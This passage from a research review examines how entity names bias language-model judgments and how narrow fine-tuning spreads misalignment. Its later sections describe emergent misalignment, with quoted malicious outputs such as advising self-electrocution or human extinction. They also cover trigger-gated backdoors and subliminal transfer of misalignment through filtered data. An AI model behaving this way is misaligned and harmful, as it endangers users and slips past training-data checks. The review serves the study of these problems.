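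The result covers only prompts in which the memorized fact is true and the text is false, so a larger model that answers "Warsaw" is giving the better answer. It might do so partly because it is better at detecting when a sentence contradicts a memorized fact. Preferring a true fact about Poland to a false one also differs from judging a company's conduct by its name when the text describes that conduct accurately. A name-swapping experiment could distinguish these two behaviors.

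## Whether swapping names matters less in larger models

Suppose a model reads that a country announced an ambitious plan but couldn't show its partners any funding for it, and is then asked whether the plan was credible. The text makes clear that it wasn't, so the model should give the same answer whether the country is Sweden or Algeria. If the answer changes with the name, the model is using something it learned about the country in training. Repeating such swaps with models of different sizes is the most direct behavioural test of displacement, because it shows whether the effect of the name shrinks as models grow.

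In the largest experiment of this kind, larger models had higher bias scores. This is weaker evidence against displacement than it seems, because the researchers calculated the scores in a way that removes the size of the entity effect. A larger model could therefore score higher even if names changed its answers less.

### An audit with 1.9 billion data points

Elbouanani and colleagues tested 16 open-weight (publicly downloadable) models with 7 to 72 billion parameters, from the Llama, Qwen, Mistral and Aya families. They swapped the names of 984 politicians, 228 countries and territories, and 1,200 companies, and gave the models four tasks for each kind of entity. All three kinds shared one task, judging the sentiment expressed towards the entity. The other tasks were more specific, such as rating a politician's leadership or a company's financial risk.

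For each task, GPT-5.1 wrote about 1,000 sentences with an X in place of the name. The content of each sentence had to imply one label without mentioning any real place or event. In one, financial disclosures reveal that X kept business ties secret from the public, so "conflict of interest" is the right label for any politician. The researchers put every name into every sentence written for its kind of entity, in English, Russian and Chinese, with four versions of the instructions. Countries alone had 228 names, 4,050 sentences and 192 combinations of model, language and instructions, which gave about 177 million data points.

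Artificial sentences might trigger biases that real ones do not. To check, the researchers calculated entities' scores on real news reports, social media posts, financial text and fact-checked statements. The correlation between these scores and those from the artificial sentences ranged from 0.57 to 0.98, depending on the model, language and dataset.

The bias score starts from the probabilities that a model gives to the possible labels. Each label l has a weight w, with higher weights for more favourable labels. The raw score of entity e on sentence j is the average weight:

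s(e, j) = Σ w(l) P(l | e, j)

In the credibility task, "credible" has a weight of 2 and "not credible" a weight of 1. If a model gives "credible" a probability of 0.1, the raw score is 2 × 0.1 + 1 × 0.9 = 1.1. The next step compares this with the scores of all the other entities on the same sentence:

δ(e, j) = (s(e, j) − μⱼ) / σⱼ

Here μⱼ is the mean and σⱼ the standard deviation of the raw scores across entities. The entity's bias score for a task, Δ(e), is the average of δ over all sentences in the task, and its overall score is the average over tasks. A positive score means the name leads to more favourable labels than the average name does in the same text.

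Sweden scored +0.62 overall and North Korea scored −1.26. Among companies, Google scored highest, at +0.82, and Venezuela's state oil company, PDVSA, scored lowest, at −0.59. Politicians from the centre to the left averaged 0.040, and those on the right and far right averaged −0.052.

The effect of a name also depended on the question. Israel averaged 0.149 on three of the tasks but −0.427 on the one about breaches of international law. The models favored European companies on product quality but were also more inclined to see them as breaking regulations. A general bias for or against a name can't explain these reversals. The models seem to combine the entity with the relation they are asked about, much as Llama's response to the name Mary Mallon depended on the laboratory result.

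The researchers compared models of different sizes by averaging the absolute values of their bias scores. This *bias magnitude* was 0.105 for larger models and 0.076 for smaller ones. The effect size, which is the difference between the means divided by a standard deviation, was 0.293. The researchers classify this as small, but the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. They also cite a matched pair of Qwen2.5 models, in which the 72-billion-parameter version deviated more from zero than the 32-billion-parameter version.

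They do not say where they drew the line between larger and smaller models, and the results do not consistently follow model size. For example, the 14-billion-parameter base version of Qwen3 was one of the most polarized. Language mattered more than size, with a magnitude of 0.203 in English, 0.085 in Chinese and 0.088 in Russian.

The researchers also compared newer models with older ones of the same size. The magnitude was 0.217 in newer Qwen models and 0.182 in older ones. The effect size was a negligible 0.054, so this is hardly evidence that newer models are more biased, but it doesn't suggest that they are less biased either.

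The effect of post-training is harder to determine. The paper gives the same pair of figures, 0.346 for instruction-tuned models and 0.432 for base models (which have had no such tuning), for both bias magnitude and variation between languages, with effect sizes of 0.086 and 0.434. One of the two pairs is probably a mistake, and the appendices do not show which. They do describe two base Qwen3 models as deviating more from zero than their tuned versions, so tuning may well reduce the scores, but it is unclear by how much.

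### What the bias score measures

Dividing by σⱼ puts tasks with different labels on a common scale. It also removes the size of the entity effect. In an invented example with two entities, A and B, and two sentences, one entity's raw score on each sentence is as far above the mean as the other's is below it.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A's distance from the mean on sentence 1 | +0.10 | +0.01 |
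| A's distance from the mean on sentence 2 | −0.10 | +0.01 |
| Standard deviation on each sentence | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| A's standardized scores | +1 and −1 | +1 and +1 |
| A's bias score | 0 | 1 |

Names shift Model 1's answers ten times as far as Model 2's, but the shifts alternate in direction, so the bias score is zero. Model 2's shifts are tiny but always go in the same direction, which gives A the highest score possible with two entities.

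The same is true with any number of entities. Suppose that a task has J sentences, and let r be the average correlation between the entities' scores on one sentence and their scores on another. On every sentence, the standardized scores have an average square of 1. For any two sentences, the average product of the scores is their correlation. Averaging Δ² over all the entities therefore gives

average of Δ² = 1/J + (1 − 1/J) r

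Doubling every raw shift would change neither r nor the result. With 1,000 sentences, a typical bias score (the square root of this average) is about 0.03 when r is 0, 0.20 when r is 0.04 and 0.30 when r is 0.09. Elbouanani and colleagues average absolute values instead of squares, which would change these numbers somewhat, but their measure also doesn't depend on the size of the raw shifts.

The higher magnitude in larger models therefore shows that they rank entities more consistently from one sentence to the next. This could be because reputation affects them more, or because their answers contain less noise, such as accidental reactions to a particular name in a particular sentence. There is some independent evidence that smaller models are noisier. Chen, Burakowski and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records*, asked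 models to vote on parliamentary motions. Smaller models sometimes changed their vote when the researchers only reworded the instructions, while GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini rarely did.

Averaging across models also complicates the comparison. Elbouanani and colleagues averaged each entity's score over the relevant settings before comparing groups, so if two models in a group disagree about a country, their scores partly cancel out. A group whose models agree could therefore have a higher magnitude than one whose models disagree, even if no individual model in it has a stronger bias.

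Consistency still matters in practice. If a bank uses a model to screen thousands of news items, random shifts will mostly average out, but a small penalty that always falls on the same company won't. The audit is good evidence that larger models have more systematic biases about entities, but it doesn't show that changing a name moves their answers further.

The appendices report the change in F1, a measure of accuracy, for each entity, but not the raw shifts in the scores. Most names had almost no effect on F1, but a few lowered it a lot. The best result for any company was 0.009 above the average, while North Korea was 0.10 below the average overall and 0.16 below it on credibility. When the researchers replaced all the names with X, accuracy did not change significantly. There is no breakdown by model size, so we can't tell whether the effect of names changes as models grow.

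### Effects in their original units

In an earlier experiment, Elbouanani, Dufraisse and Popescu put the names of 1,319 politicians into 450 sentences from European news reports (*Analyzing Political Bias in LLMs via Target-Oriented Sentiment Classification*, 2025). Seven models classified the sentiment towards each politician as negative, neutral or positive, in six languages. The researchers subtracted the overall mean from the average scores but did not standardize them by dividing by the standard deviation, so the differences between scores keep their original size.

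Averaged over all the models, Donald Trump scored −0.23, John F. Kennedy +0.13 and Adolf Hitler −0.81. If the three labels count as −1, 0 and 1, Trump's score is equivalent to a label one step lower than the average politician's in 23 of every 100 sentences. The effects are large for these famous names.

The size comparison uses two pairs of models, Llama 3 with 8 and 70 billion parameters and Qwen with 7 and 72 billion. In both pairs, the larger model rated right-wing and far-right politicians more negatively and those from the left to the centre-right more positively. In Arabic, the smaller Llama had no significant bias against the far right, but the larger one did. These results are better evidence against absolute displacement than the audit's, because the effects are in their original units and each pair comes from one developer.

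This is not conclusive, though, because shifts in opposite directions still cancel out in a group average. If a small model raised a politician's label in one sentence and lowered it in another, the average would hide both changes. The larger models clearly had a greater net bias about political groups, but the smaller ones might have changed just as many answers more haphazardly.

The researchers do have a measure that avoids this problem. For each sentence, they took the share p of names that received each label and calculated the entropy:

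H = −Σ p log p

They then averaged H over the sentences. For a sentence, H is 0 if every politician gets the same label, about 0.47 (with base-2 logarithms) if 90% of the names get "negative" and 10% get "neutral", and 1 if the names are split evenly between two labels. A name that changes the label adds to the entropy in either direction. The entropy was above zero in all 42 combinations of model and language, but the paper's conclusions about model size come from the averages by political group, not from entropy.

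Larger models also performed better on the original news reports. The larger Llama's F1 score was 0.74 in French and 0.71 in Arabic, compared with 0.66 and 0.63 for the smaller one. Names could therefore still matter less relative to the politician's conduct in larger models, but neither study tested this, because neither changed the conduct as well as the name.

### Reputation and the sound of a name

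A name can affect a model's output even if the model knows nothing about the person. To separate this effect from the effect of what models know about real politicians, Elbouanani and colleagues (2025) replaced each politician with a fictional person of the same gender, birth year and country. The political differences largely disappeared, so most of the bias came from what the models had learned about the real politicians. Smaller differences remained among the fictional people, with women averaging +0.03 and men −0.01, and several of the lowest-scoring names were Russian or Hungarian.

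The sound of a name may matter more when the politician is obscure. In the later audit, the pairs of politicians that models treated most alike often shared little besides a first name, as with two men named Piotr and two named Rafael. Elbouanani and colleagues suggest that a model relies on the associations of a first name when it has little information about the individual.

This suggests one way the entity effect could grow with capability. The evidence from factual recall showed that larger models have learned more about obscure people and companies. A small model might treat a little-known politician named Piotr like anyone else with that name, while a larger one might associate him with a particular reputation. Neither study tested this directly, but comparing famous and obscure names at each model size would be a simple check.

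### Swapping the party behind a motion

Chen and colleagues measured the entity effect in votes. They collected 2,701 motions from the Dutch parliament, 10,584 from the Norwegian and 2,480 from the Spanish. Models voted on each motion without knowing who had proposed it, then voted again after the researchers attributed it to each party in turn. For party x, the entity bias index is

EBI(x) = (1/n) Σ [R(x, i) − R(–, i)] × 100%

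R is 1 for a vote in favour and 0 for a vote against, and the dash means that the prompt names no party. If a model supports 60 of 100 motions when no party is named but only 52 when the same motions are attributed to party x, the index is −8%. Like the averages for politicians, the index shows the size of the net effect, but opposite changes cancel out.

Most models became less supportive when a motion came from a right-wing conservative or far-right party. The pattern was especially clear in Llama 3 8B and the two GPT models. Llama 2 7B instead tended to become more supportive whichever party the motion came from, most of all in Spain. If support rises for every party, the model is responding to the mention of a party rather than to its reputation, so the differences between parties are more informative than the comparison with anonymous motions.

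Llama 3 8B is newer and more capable than Llama 2 7B but only slightly larger. It reacted more selectively to party names, not just more weakly. The two models also differ in training data and post-training, so the comparison can't show what caused the change. Chen and colleagues did not compare sizes within a family either. Their open models, apart from any language-specific ones, had between 7 and 9 billion parameters, and OpenAI has not published the sizes of its GPT models.

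These votes also have no correct answer, unlike the audit's sentences. Who proposed a motion can be relevant to what it would mean in practice, and human legislators take it into account. A model that does the same is relying on an entity but not necessarily making a mistake.

### When memory and the text disagree

In the audit, a name matters because what the model has memorized competes with the text. Longpre and colleagues had already studied a sharper form of this conflict in 2021. They took passages that contained the answer to a question and replaced the answer with another name of the same kind. The question-answering models of the time often still gave the original answer because they had memorized it.

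Larger Pythia models tend to answer with the capital they memorized rather than a false one given in the prompt, which suggests that this problem can get worse with size. But the result may not carry over to today's assistants, because the Pythia models were not trained to follow instructions, and post-training can teach a model when to rely on a document it is given.

The audit also tests conflicts between a sentence and a country's reputation. Unlike a country's capital, a reputation is only a tendency, so if a sentence says that North Korea kept a particular promise, the model should accept this despite the country's record. Elbouanani and colleagues describe failing to accept such information as a kind of hallucination, in which learned associations replace the information in the prompt. In their test of humanitarian resilience, for example, models systematically rated conflict regions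 as less resilient, even though the sentences were the same for every country.

More knowledge could help a model spot false claims about capitals, but it could also harm it by giving it more reputations to rely on when it should be judging the evidence in front of it. A capable model would need to tell these situations apart. The higher bias scores suggest that the larger models in the audit had not learned to do this reliably, although all of them date from 2023 to 2025.

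### Recalling a fact through an indirect question

Larger models seem to get better at working out which entity a question is about. *Evaluating Contextually Mediated Factual Recall in Multilingual Large Language Models* (Liu, Xiong and Schütze, 2026) compares direct questions, such as "What is the capital of Germany?", with short stories. In the story version, Alex arrives in Germany and heads for the country's political capital, and the model has to name the city. Both versions require the same fact, but in the story the model must first connect the question to the right country.

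The experiment covered nine models from three families and 1,742 facts in five languages. The stories generally lowered accuracy, but the loss was smaller in larger LLaMA and Gemma models. This trend was weaker in the Qwen family. For the three relations that the stories hurt most in English, the table shows how many facts each model got right when asked directly but wrong in the story. Models are listed from smallest to largest within each family.

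| Family and parameters | Native language (130 facts) | Capital (336 facts) | Headquarters (51 facts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, 1 → 3 → 8 billion | 22 → 4 → 6 | 33 → 14 → 13 | 10 → 4 → 0 |
| Qwen, 1.7 → 4 → 8 billion | 7 → 3 → 2 | 23 → 10 → 26 | 3 → 5 → 2 |
| Gemma, 1 → 4 → 12 billion | 12 → 6 → 2 | 30 → 45 → 43 | 7 → 4 → 2 |

The largest model in each family made fewer of these errors than the smallest on questions about native languages and headquarters. Capitals were an exception. The largest Gemma model correctly answered 92.6% of the direct questions about capitals but only 80.4% of those in story form. The gap was narrower for the smallest Gemma model, which scored 87.5% and 81.8%. Liu and colleagues conclude that size alone can't explain how well models answer indirect questions.

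The improvement is evidence of abstraction, because the model has to track what Alex and Germany each do in the story. But the right answer still depends completely on the name "Germany", so the improvement is not evidence that abstraction is displacing reliance on specific entities.

Alex's name is a better test because it has no bearing on the answer. Liu and colleagues first used made-up names that did not appear in any of the large text collections they searched, so models were unlikely to have associations with them. When they replaced these with common real names, accuracy rose in some cases and fell in others, with no consistent pattern across models or languages.

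They also put names from five linguistic backgrounds into the English stories. The gap in accuracy between the best and worst background was 0.7 percentage points in both the smallest and largest LLaMA models. From the smallest model to the largest, it fell from 1.0 to 0.8 points in Gemma and from 0.6 to 0.5 in Qwen. These gaps are so small that larger models had little room to improve. Averaging over many names could hide the effects of individual ones, but even models with about a billion parameters seem able to ignore a bystander's name when it is irrelevant to the answer.

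### Names in reasoning problems

Changing the names in an arithmetic problem doesn't change the answer, so it shouldn't affect a model's accuracy. In 2024, Mirzadeh and colleagues turned school mathematics problems into templates to create GSM-Symbolic, a test in which names and numbers can be changed separately. Changing the names caused some variation in accuracy, but changing the numbers caused more. These results are consistent with models treating names mostly as placeholders, although a model with a fully general method should have coped with new numbers as well.

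A comparison between names and numbers does not show whether larger models are less sensitive to names. Qin and colleagues' family puzzles are more relevant, because larger models could solve them even without familiar names. But smaller models had trouble with the puzzles in general. Larger models gained the ability to follow the relations, but it is less clear that smaller models relied more on names.

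Tests with invented languages go further by making familiar word patterns lead to the wrong answer. *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* gave several models the rules of fictional languages but no examples of correct output. The rules combined features that are rare or absent in real languages, so a model that just continued with likely words would usually break them. In one group of tasks, the models had to preserve the relations in a text while its surface form changed radically.

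The researchers collected 50 outputs for each model and rule. For every rule, at least one model clearly followed it, and for most rules, most of the models did. Some translations matched the answer key exactly. The base Llama model's outputs also shifted in the right direction, but less than those of the other models. These results are hard to explain if models only reproduce common sequences of words, and they show that models can act on a relation they know only from a description.

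The study has little bearing on whether larger models rely less on specific entities. Its tasks did not involve swapping the names of people or companies, and the researchers state that they did not choose their models to compare sizes. A model could follow the rules of an invented language perfectly and still give North Korea a lower credibility rating than Sweden for the same conduct.

The way models learn may explain why names matter much more in some tasks than in others. The name of the person buying apples does not help a model predict the total, so training does not reward using it. A model does need the name to complete "The capital of Kenya is". Judging a country's conduct differs from both tasks because the country's reputation helps predict what people will write even when it is irrelevant to the case. News reports about North Korea are often negative, and a model will predict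 them better if it has learned this pattern.

If this explanation is right, larger models trained in the same way should be better at ignoring names in arithmetic and logic but depend on them just as much to recall facts. In evaluation, they should learn reputations more thoroughly and apply them more consistently, unless post-training teaches them not to. The results so far are compatible with these predictions, but the evidence on evaluation would be much stronger if researchers published the raw shifts for small and large models from the same family.

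## Whether a narrow bias spreads through shared representations

Name swaps show how strongly a model reacts to reputations it has learned, but not whether a bias about one subject affects its answers on others. Narrow fine-tuning can test that if there is a control. If a model trained on bad advice about cars changes its answers on other subjects, and a copy trained on good advice about cars does not, the bad advice is the likely cause.

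### One training step

The simplest model of spread has a single layer of adjustable weights. Let h(x) be the network's internal vector for an input x, which stays fixed for now, and let w be a list of weights. The output is

f(x) = w · h(x)

The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up the results. Suppose f rates how disloyal an act is, and example A describes a bank clerk who reports fraud. The training text implies a rating of y, so the model's error is e = y − f(A). With a loss of ½e², one gradient step of size η changes the weights by

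Δw = η e h(A)

The rating of another act, B, changes too, because it uses the same weights:

Δf(B) = Δw · h(B) = η e [h(A) · h(B)]

The product in brackets is the *overlap* between the two representations. With a step size of 0.1, an error of 1 and vectors of length 1, the rating of A rises by 0.1. B's rating rises by 0.08 if B is a nurse who reports her hospital and the overlap is 0.8, but by only 0.01 if B is a goalkeeper who changes clubs and the overlap is 0.1.

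So how far a bias spreads depends on how much the representations of different inputs overlap, whether or not abstraction causes the overlap. The representations of the clerk and the nurse might overlap because the network represents "reported an employer" in both cases. Two inputs' representations can also overlap because the inputs mention the same country, have the same layout or involve features that happen to share dimensions through superposition. A more abstract representation could reduce spread by separating cases that a cruder one had merged.

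Corrections spread the same way biases do. If a later example shows that the clerk was not disloyal, the error is negative, and the nurse's rating falls along with the clerk's. An error of −1 would lower the nurse's rating by 0.08.

In a real network, training changes every layer, including the ones that produce h(x). The formula still holds for one small step if we replace h(A) and h(B) with the gradients of f at A and B. Influence functions use a similar product of gradients, with a correction for curvature. Over many steps the gradients also change, so the formula is only a rough guide.

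### From insecure code to unrelated questions

In the best-known case of spread, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on about 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave some malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. It told users to electrocute themselves and advocated wiping out humanity, according to the summary in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026). Researchers call this *emergent misalignment*, where "misalignment" means behaviour that conflicts with human values or interests.

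The rate depends heavily on the questions. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point out that it was 20% on eight questions the original team selected for their interesting results, but 6% on 48 questions the team registered in advance.

Betley and colleagues also trained models on secure code and on insecure code that the prompts presented as educational. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that neither caused misalignment. The educational version is the more informative control, because it should have caused misalignment too if insecure code itself were responsible. The models seem to have generalized from something about giving people harmful code without telling them.

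Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) showed in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* that training on bad data other than code can also cause broad misalignment. They generated 6,000 questions in each of eight areas, including health, law, personal finance and car maintenance, and wrote correct, subtly incorrect and obviously incorrect answers to each. GPT-4o became broadly misaligned after training on either kind of incorrect answer in any of the areas, but not after training on the correct answers. When asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme.

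Reinforcement learning gave similar results. The researchers rewarded a reasoning model for inaccurate answers without giving it any to copy. Because a reward carries much less information than a written answer, they suggest that training may draw on a representation of misalignment that the model already has.

### A feature for a type of character

To look for that representation, Wang and colleagues used a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that breaks each activation vector into a small number of features. They trained it on part of GPT-4o's pretraining data and got 2.1 million features. They then compared how active the features were on test questions before and after fine-tuning, and selected the 1,000 whose activity had increased most.

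A feature's increased activity is only correlated with misalignment, so the researchers also added each of these features to the original model's activations to test its effect. Ten features controlled misalignment most strongly. Adding the strongest made ordinary GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it from the misaligned models made them behave better. The researchers call it the "toxic persona" feature because, in pretraining text, it is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Several of the other nine respond to sarcasm or satire.

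Their explanation fits the overlap formula. During pretraining, a model learns the way many kinds of characters talk. The training rewards bad car advice, and strengthening a feature for an unpleasant character makes that advice more probable. The same feature also affects what the model writes about money or power, so those answers change too.

This is good evidence that a narrow lesson can spread through a shared representation, but weaker evidence for the account of abstract relations, because a type of character is not a relation such as "broke a promise to". A model could have a feature for toxic speakers without having a general representation of betraying an employer.

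The feature is also only part of the explanation, since Wang and colleagues found that different training sets made models misaligned in different ways. Models trained on insecure code were more likely to mention a desire for control, while those trained on bad advice were more likely to give harmful advice.

### Whether overlap predicts where a bias goes

If a bias spreads because representations overlap, researchers should be able to predict before fine-tuning which answers will change. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested this on six models from the Qwen, Gemma and Olmo families, using data sets of insecure code and bad medical, financial and sports advice. For each of 822 test prompts, the researchers measured how far its activations in the original model were from the average for the training prompts. After fine-tuning, they had another model rate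 how harmful the answers were.

After fine-tuning, prompts closer to the training data generally got more harmful answers. The correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and data set. It was only −0.07 before fine-tuning, so the pattern was not simply due to nearby prompts already getting more harmful answers.

The correlation probably makes prediction look easier than it is. Li and colleagues reported the result for the layer that worked best and averaged the ratings over groups of up to 20 prompts, which removes much of the noise. In the three advice data sets, prompts close to the training data were also more open-ended, which leaves more room for a harmful answer. Open-endedness does not explain the result for insecure code, where it was not strongly related to distance from the training data.

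They also changed the format of the training data but kept its content. In one original data set, a user asks what music the assistant likes, and the answer reveals unpopular taste. In the new version, the user asks for a code function that returns the assistant's favourite music. Training on code instead of advice or conversation roughly halved misalignment on average. A model that had learned only an abstract lesson from the content should have been much less sensitive to the format.

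Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, separated topic from task, which most experiments mix together. They combined three topics (medicine, finance and sports) with four tasks (giving advice, tutoring, critique and summarizing). They fine-tuned a model on harmful answers for one combination at a time and tested it on all twelve. Misalignment spread more to the same task on a new topic than to a new task on the same topic. For example, training on bad medical advice affected the model's financial advice more than its summaries of medical texts.

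This result is closer to what we would expect if a narrow bias spreads, since the bias followed what the model was doing rather than what the text was about. But "giving advice" is a kind of response, and the result could partly reflect how much opportunity for harm each task gives the model. Askin and colleagues found that, even within the same task, models were misaligned more often on prompts that left more room for a plausible harmful answer.

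Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, found clearer problems for the simple formula. They strengthened 24 traits one at a time, including cooperation, sycophancy and spitefulness, and measured the effect on all the others. In the formula, the overlap between two traits is the same in both directions, so training either one should affect the other by a similar amount. But the correlation between the effects in the two directions was only 0.18 with ordinary fine-tuning on 50 examples, and 0.56 with a form of reinforcement learning.

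One reason may be that the models also tended to change in certain ways regardless of which trait the researchers trained. If almost any fine-tuning makes a model more spiteful, training it to be cooperative will also make it more spiteful, but training it to be spiteful need not change how cooperative it is. Fine-tuning also changes the representations, which the simple formula treats as fixed.

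The pattern of spread was nevertheless similar across models, with a correlation of 0.71 between one model's results and those of the others. The pattern was harder to predict from the meaning of the traits, and forecasts by Claude Opus 5.5, a model from Anthropic, had a correlation of at most about 0.35 with the actual results. Training for cooperation made models more willing to comply with harmful requests and less agreeable, although psychologists would predict the opposite. Traits that aren't closely related in people can evidently overlap inside a network.

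### Birds, cities and fish

The misalignment experiments train models to do something harmful, so other harmful behaviour may not be very surprising. In a later 2025 study, Betley, Cocola and colleagues fine-tuned a model on harmless material about archaic bird names. Its answers on other subjects also shifted.

*Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) describes a similar case, in which a model learned only to match numbers with cities. Asked for a place related to the number 91, for example, it answered "Danzig", the German name for the Polish city of Gdańsk. The training data contained no nationalist text, but the model began to express German nationalism unprompted and talk about Germany's imperial and Nazi history.

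This experiment is probably the closest of these to the spread of a political bias, and it seems to depend on knowledge of entities. To connect "Danzig" to German nationalism, a model must know what people associate with the name, and it could not have made the connection if abstract relations had replaced that knowledge. So a bias can spread without abstract relations replacing knowledge of entities, and here knowledge of specific places seems to have helped it spread.

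A bias can also stop spreading at an identifiable boundary. Another model in the same study learned to put a poisonous ingredient into about 30% of its fish recipes but not into other recipes. It also gave dangerous advice on other subjects, but only when the prompt mentioned the sea. Similarly, Hunter and colleagues describe a model that learned to write insecure code only after a particular trigger, and its broader misalignment also appeared only with the trigger. Both cases fit the overlap formula better than the idea that the model has become malicious in general.

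Li and colleagues make that criticism of the persona explanation directly. When they instructed models to act evil, or showed them examples of evil answers, harmfulness no longer fell reliably with distance from the training data. They conclude that emergent misalignment is not a wholesale switch to an evil character. However, the correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged near zero for the instructed models only because it was −0.66 in an Olmo model and +0.69 in a Gemma model.

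They also found that misaligned models do not all share one internal direction. In the Olmo model, training on medical advice and training on financial advice produced similar directions, but the medical direction was nearly at right angles to the insecure-code direction. Removing the insecure-code direction from the model trained on bad medical advice increased its misalignment rate from 4.5% to 15.3%. This result conflicts less with the findings of Wang and colleagues, who identified several features and noticed that insecure code activated a different mixture of them.

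### Model size and family

If abstraction grows with capability and makes narrow lessons spread, those lessons should spread further in larger models. The evidence is mixed. Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 open models on insecure code and copies of them on secure code, then had both versions complete 240 neutral sentences. For the sentence beginning "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would", the DeepSeek-V3.1 version trained on secure code wrote about ending the friendship, while the version trained on insecure code wrote about tracking the person down with a gun.

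They rated the answers from 0 to 10 and repeated the training with a second random seed. Only the two largest chat models showed a significant effect both times. After training on insecure code, DeepSeek-V3.1, with 671 billion parameters, scored 3.1 and 4.4 points worse, and Qwen3-235B scored 1.0 and 1.2 points worse. Three other models showed an effect in one run, and the remaining seven showed none in either. The correlation between size and misalignment was 0.67 when GPT-4o, whose size is an outside estimate, was included.

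Domingues and colleagues found no clear relationship with size in eight open models. They fine-tuned each model on 13 data sets and tested it for eight kinds of bad behaviour, leaving out test items from the same domain as the training data. If r is how often a model showed the behaviour before fine-tuning and r′ how often it did afterwards, the shift is

Δ = (r′ − r) / (1 − r)

For example, a rise from 10% to 28% is a shift of 0.2, because 18 points is a fifth of the 90 points between 10% and 100%. The table gives the average shift for each model.

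| Model | Parameters (billions) | Average shift |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 | 4 | 0.217 |
| Qwen3 | 8 | 0.236 |
| Gemma-3 | 12 | 0.220 |
| Ministral-3 | 14 | 0.565 |
| Qwen3.8 | 27 | 0.001 |
| Gemma-4 | 31 | 0.079 |
| Qwen3 | 32 | 0.197 |
| Llama-3.3 | 70 | 0.306 |

The two comparisons between models of different sizes in the same family are the most useful. In Gemma-3, the shift was almost the same at 4 and 12 billion parameters, and in Qwen3 it was slightly smaller at 32 billion than at 8 billion. Models trained on good answers to the same prompts barely changed, so the shifts came from the bad answers. Ministral's high score may partly reflect lost ability, because its scores on tests of knowledge, mathematics and following instructions fell by nearly seven percentage points.

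The two studies may not conflict, because Domingues and colleagues tested no models above 70 billion parameters and Schreiber and Goldstein's correlation depends on models above 200 billion. But the models above 200 billion also differ in ways other than size. The base version of DeepSeek-V3.1 has the same 671 billion parameters as the chat version and showed a significant effect in only one of two runs. Schreiber and Goldstein also found that models that were better aligned to begin with deteriorated more, even after controlling for size. Large models may therefore show a larger effect because they started out better aligned, rather than because their representations are more abstract.

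The model size at which spread appears also depends on the training data. Wang and colleagues cite earlier work in which models with 14 billion parameters gave misaligned answers 40% of the time. When Schreiber and Goldstein trained on reckless medical advice instead of code, all 12 models became misaligned on their test, and the correlation with size rose to 0.90. Medical advice is closer to questions about harm and safety, so the overlap formula predicts a broader effect, but this similarity also makes the test less demanding.

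Capability also grows during pretraining, so the connection can also be tested on versions of a model saved at different points. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) applied the same insecure-code fine-tuning to such versions. Some became more misaligned and others slightly safer, and the effect switched direction repeatedly as pretraining went on. If the spread of a narrow bias depended mainly on how much a model had learned, it should have increased more steadily.

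### Traits that pass through unrelated text

A trait can also spread through text that has nothing to do with it. Cloud and colleagues (2025) called this *subliminal learning*. In one example, they had a model that preferred owls generate sequences of numbers, and a second model trained on those numbers came to prefer owls too. According to *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), the effect was reliable in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, and researchers have also found it in open models with 4 and 7 billion parameters.

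The simple model from the start of this section shows how this could happen. Suppose the student has weights w and the teacher has weights w + d, where d is the difference that makes it love owls. If both use the same h(x), their outputs on a neutral input x differ by d · h(x). Training the student to match the teacher changes its weights by

Δw = η [d · h(x)] h(x)

To see how far this moves the student in the teacher's direction, take the product with d:

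d · Δw = η [d · h(x)]²

A square cannot be negative, so a small step never moves the student away from the teacher, whatever the text is about. If d has length 1, its overlap with h(x) is 0.2, and the step size is 0.1, the student moves 0.004 toward the teacher. Thousands of varied examples can bring it much closer. The argument holds only if the two models start from the same network, because otherwise they would not share h(x).

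Askin and colleagues tested how much misalignment one model can pass to another through training data that appears harmless. They trained a copy of Llama-3.1-8B on harmful answers, which raised its rate of misaligned answers from 6.7% to 83.3%. They then had this model answer harmless prompts on many topics and filtered out any misaligned answers. A second copy of the original model, trained on the remaining answers, gave misaligned answers 57.6% of the time. Training on the first model's solutions to mathematics problems instead raised the rate to 25.6%.

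In another version, the student read correct reference solutions to the mathematics problems, and the teacher provided only its probabilities for each next token. The student's misalignment rate still reached 21.8%. The teacher hadn't written those solutions, so their wording could not have carried a hidden signal from it.

Subliminal learning makes it hard to use the spread of a bias as evidence of abstraction. A preference for owls can spread through lists of numbers, even though the numbers have no obvious relation to owls. So when a bias reaches a new subject, that doesn't show the model has understood the two subjects as similar.

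The effect may depend on the training method. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes it to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by training a small set of added weights instead of the whole network. Askin and colleagues also used LoRA, as did Domingues and colleagues. The latter suggest that LoRA may explain why Qwen3.8 hardly changed, because it left one of the main components untouched in most of that model's layers.

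### How partial the effects are

Training a model on one trait usually changes its other traits much less. Hunter and colleagues found that the other traits typically changed by about a quarter as much on average, and this ratio was similar in models with 9 and 120 billion parameters. Some traits also spread more than others. In *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026), when models were fine-tuned in one field, sycophancy and confident fabrication spread to health, careers and car maintenance more strongly than malice did.

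A model with a low overall rate of misaligned answers can still have a specific bias. When Domingues and colleagues trained models on insecure code, the average rate of misaligned answers to the eight original questions was zero, but the same models shifted by 0.18 on a separate test of discrimination. This suggests that teaching a model to write insecure code can affect how it treats groups of people, although some wrong answers on that test may reflect lost ability rather than prejudice.

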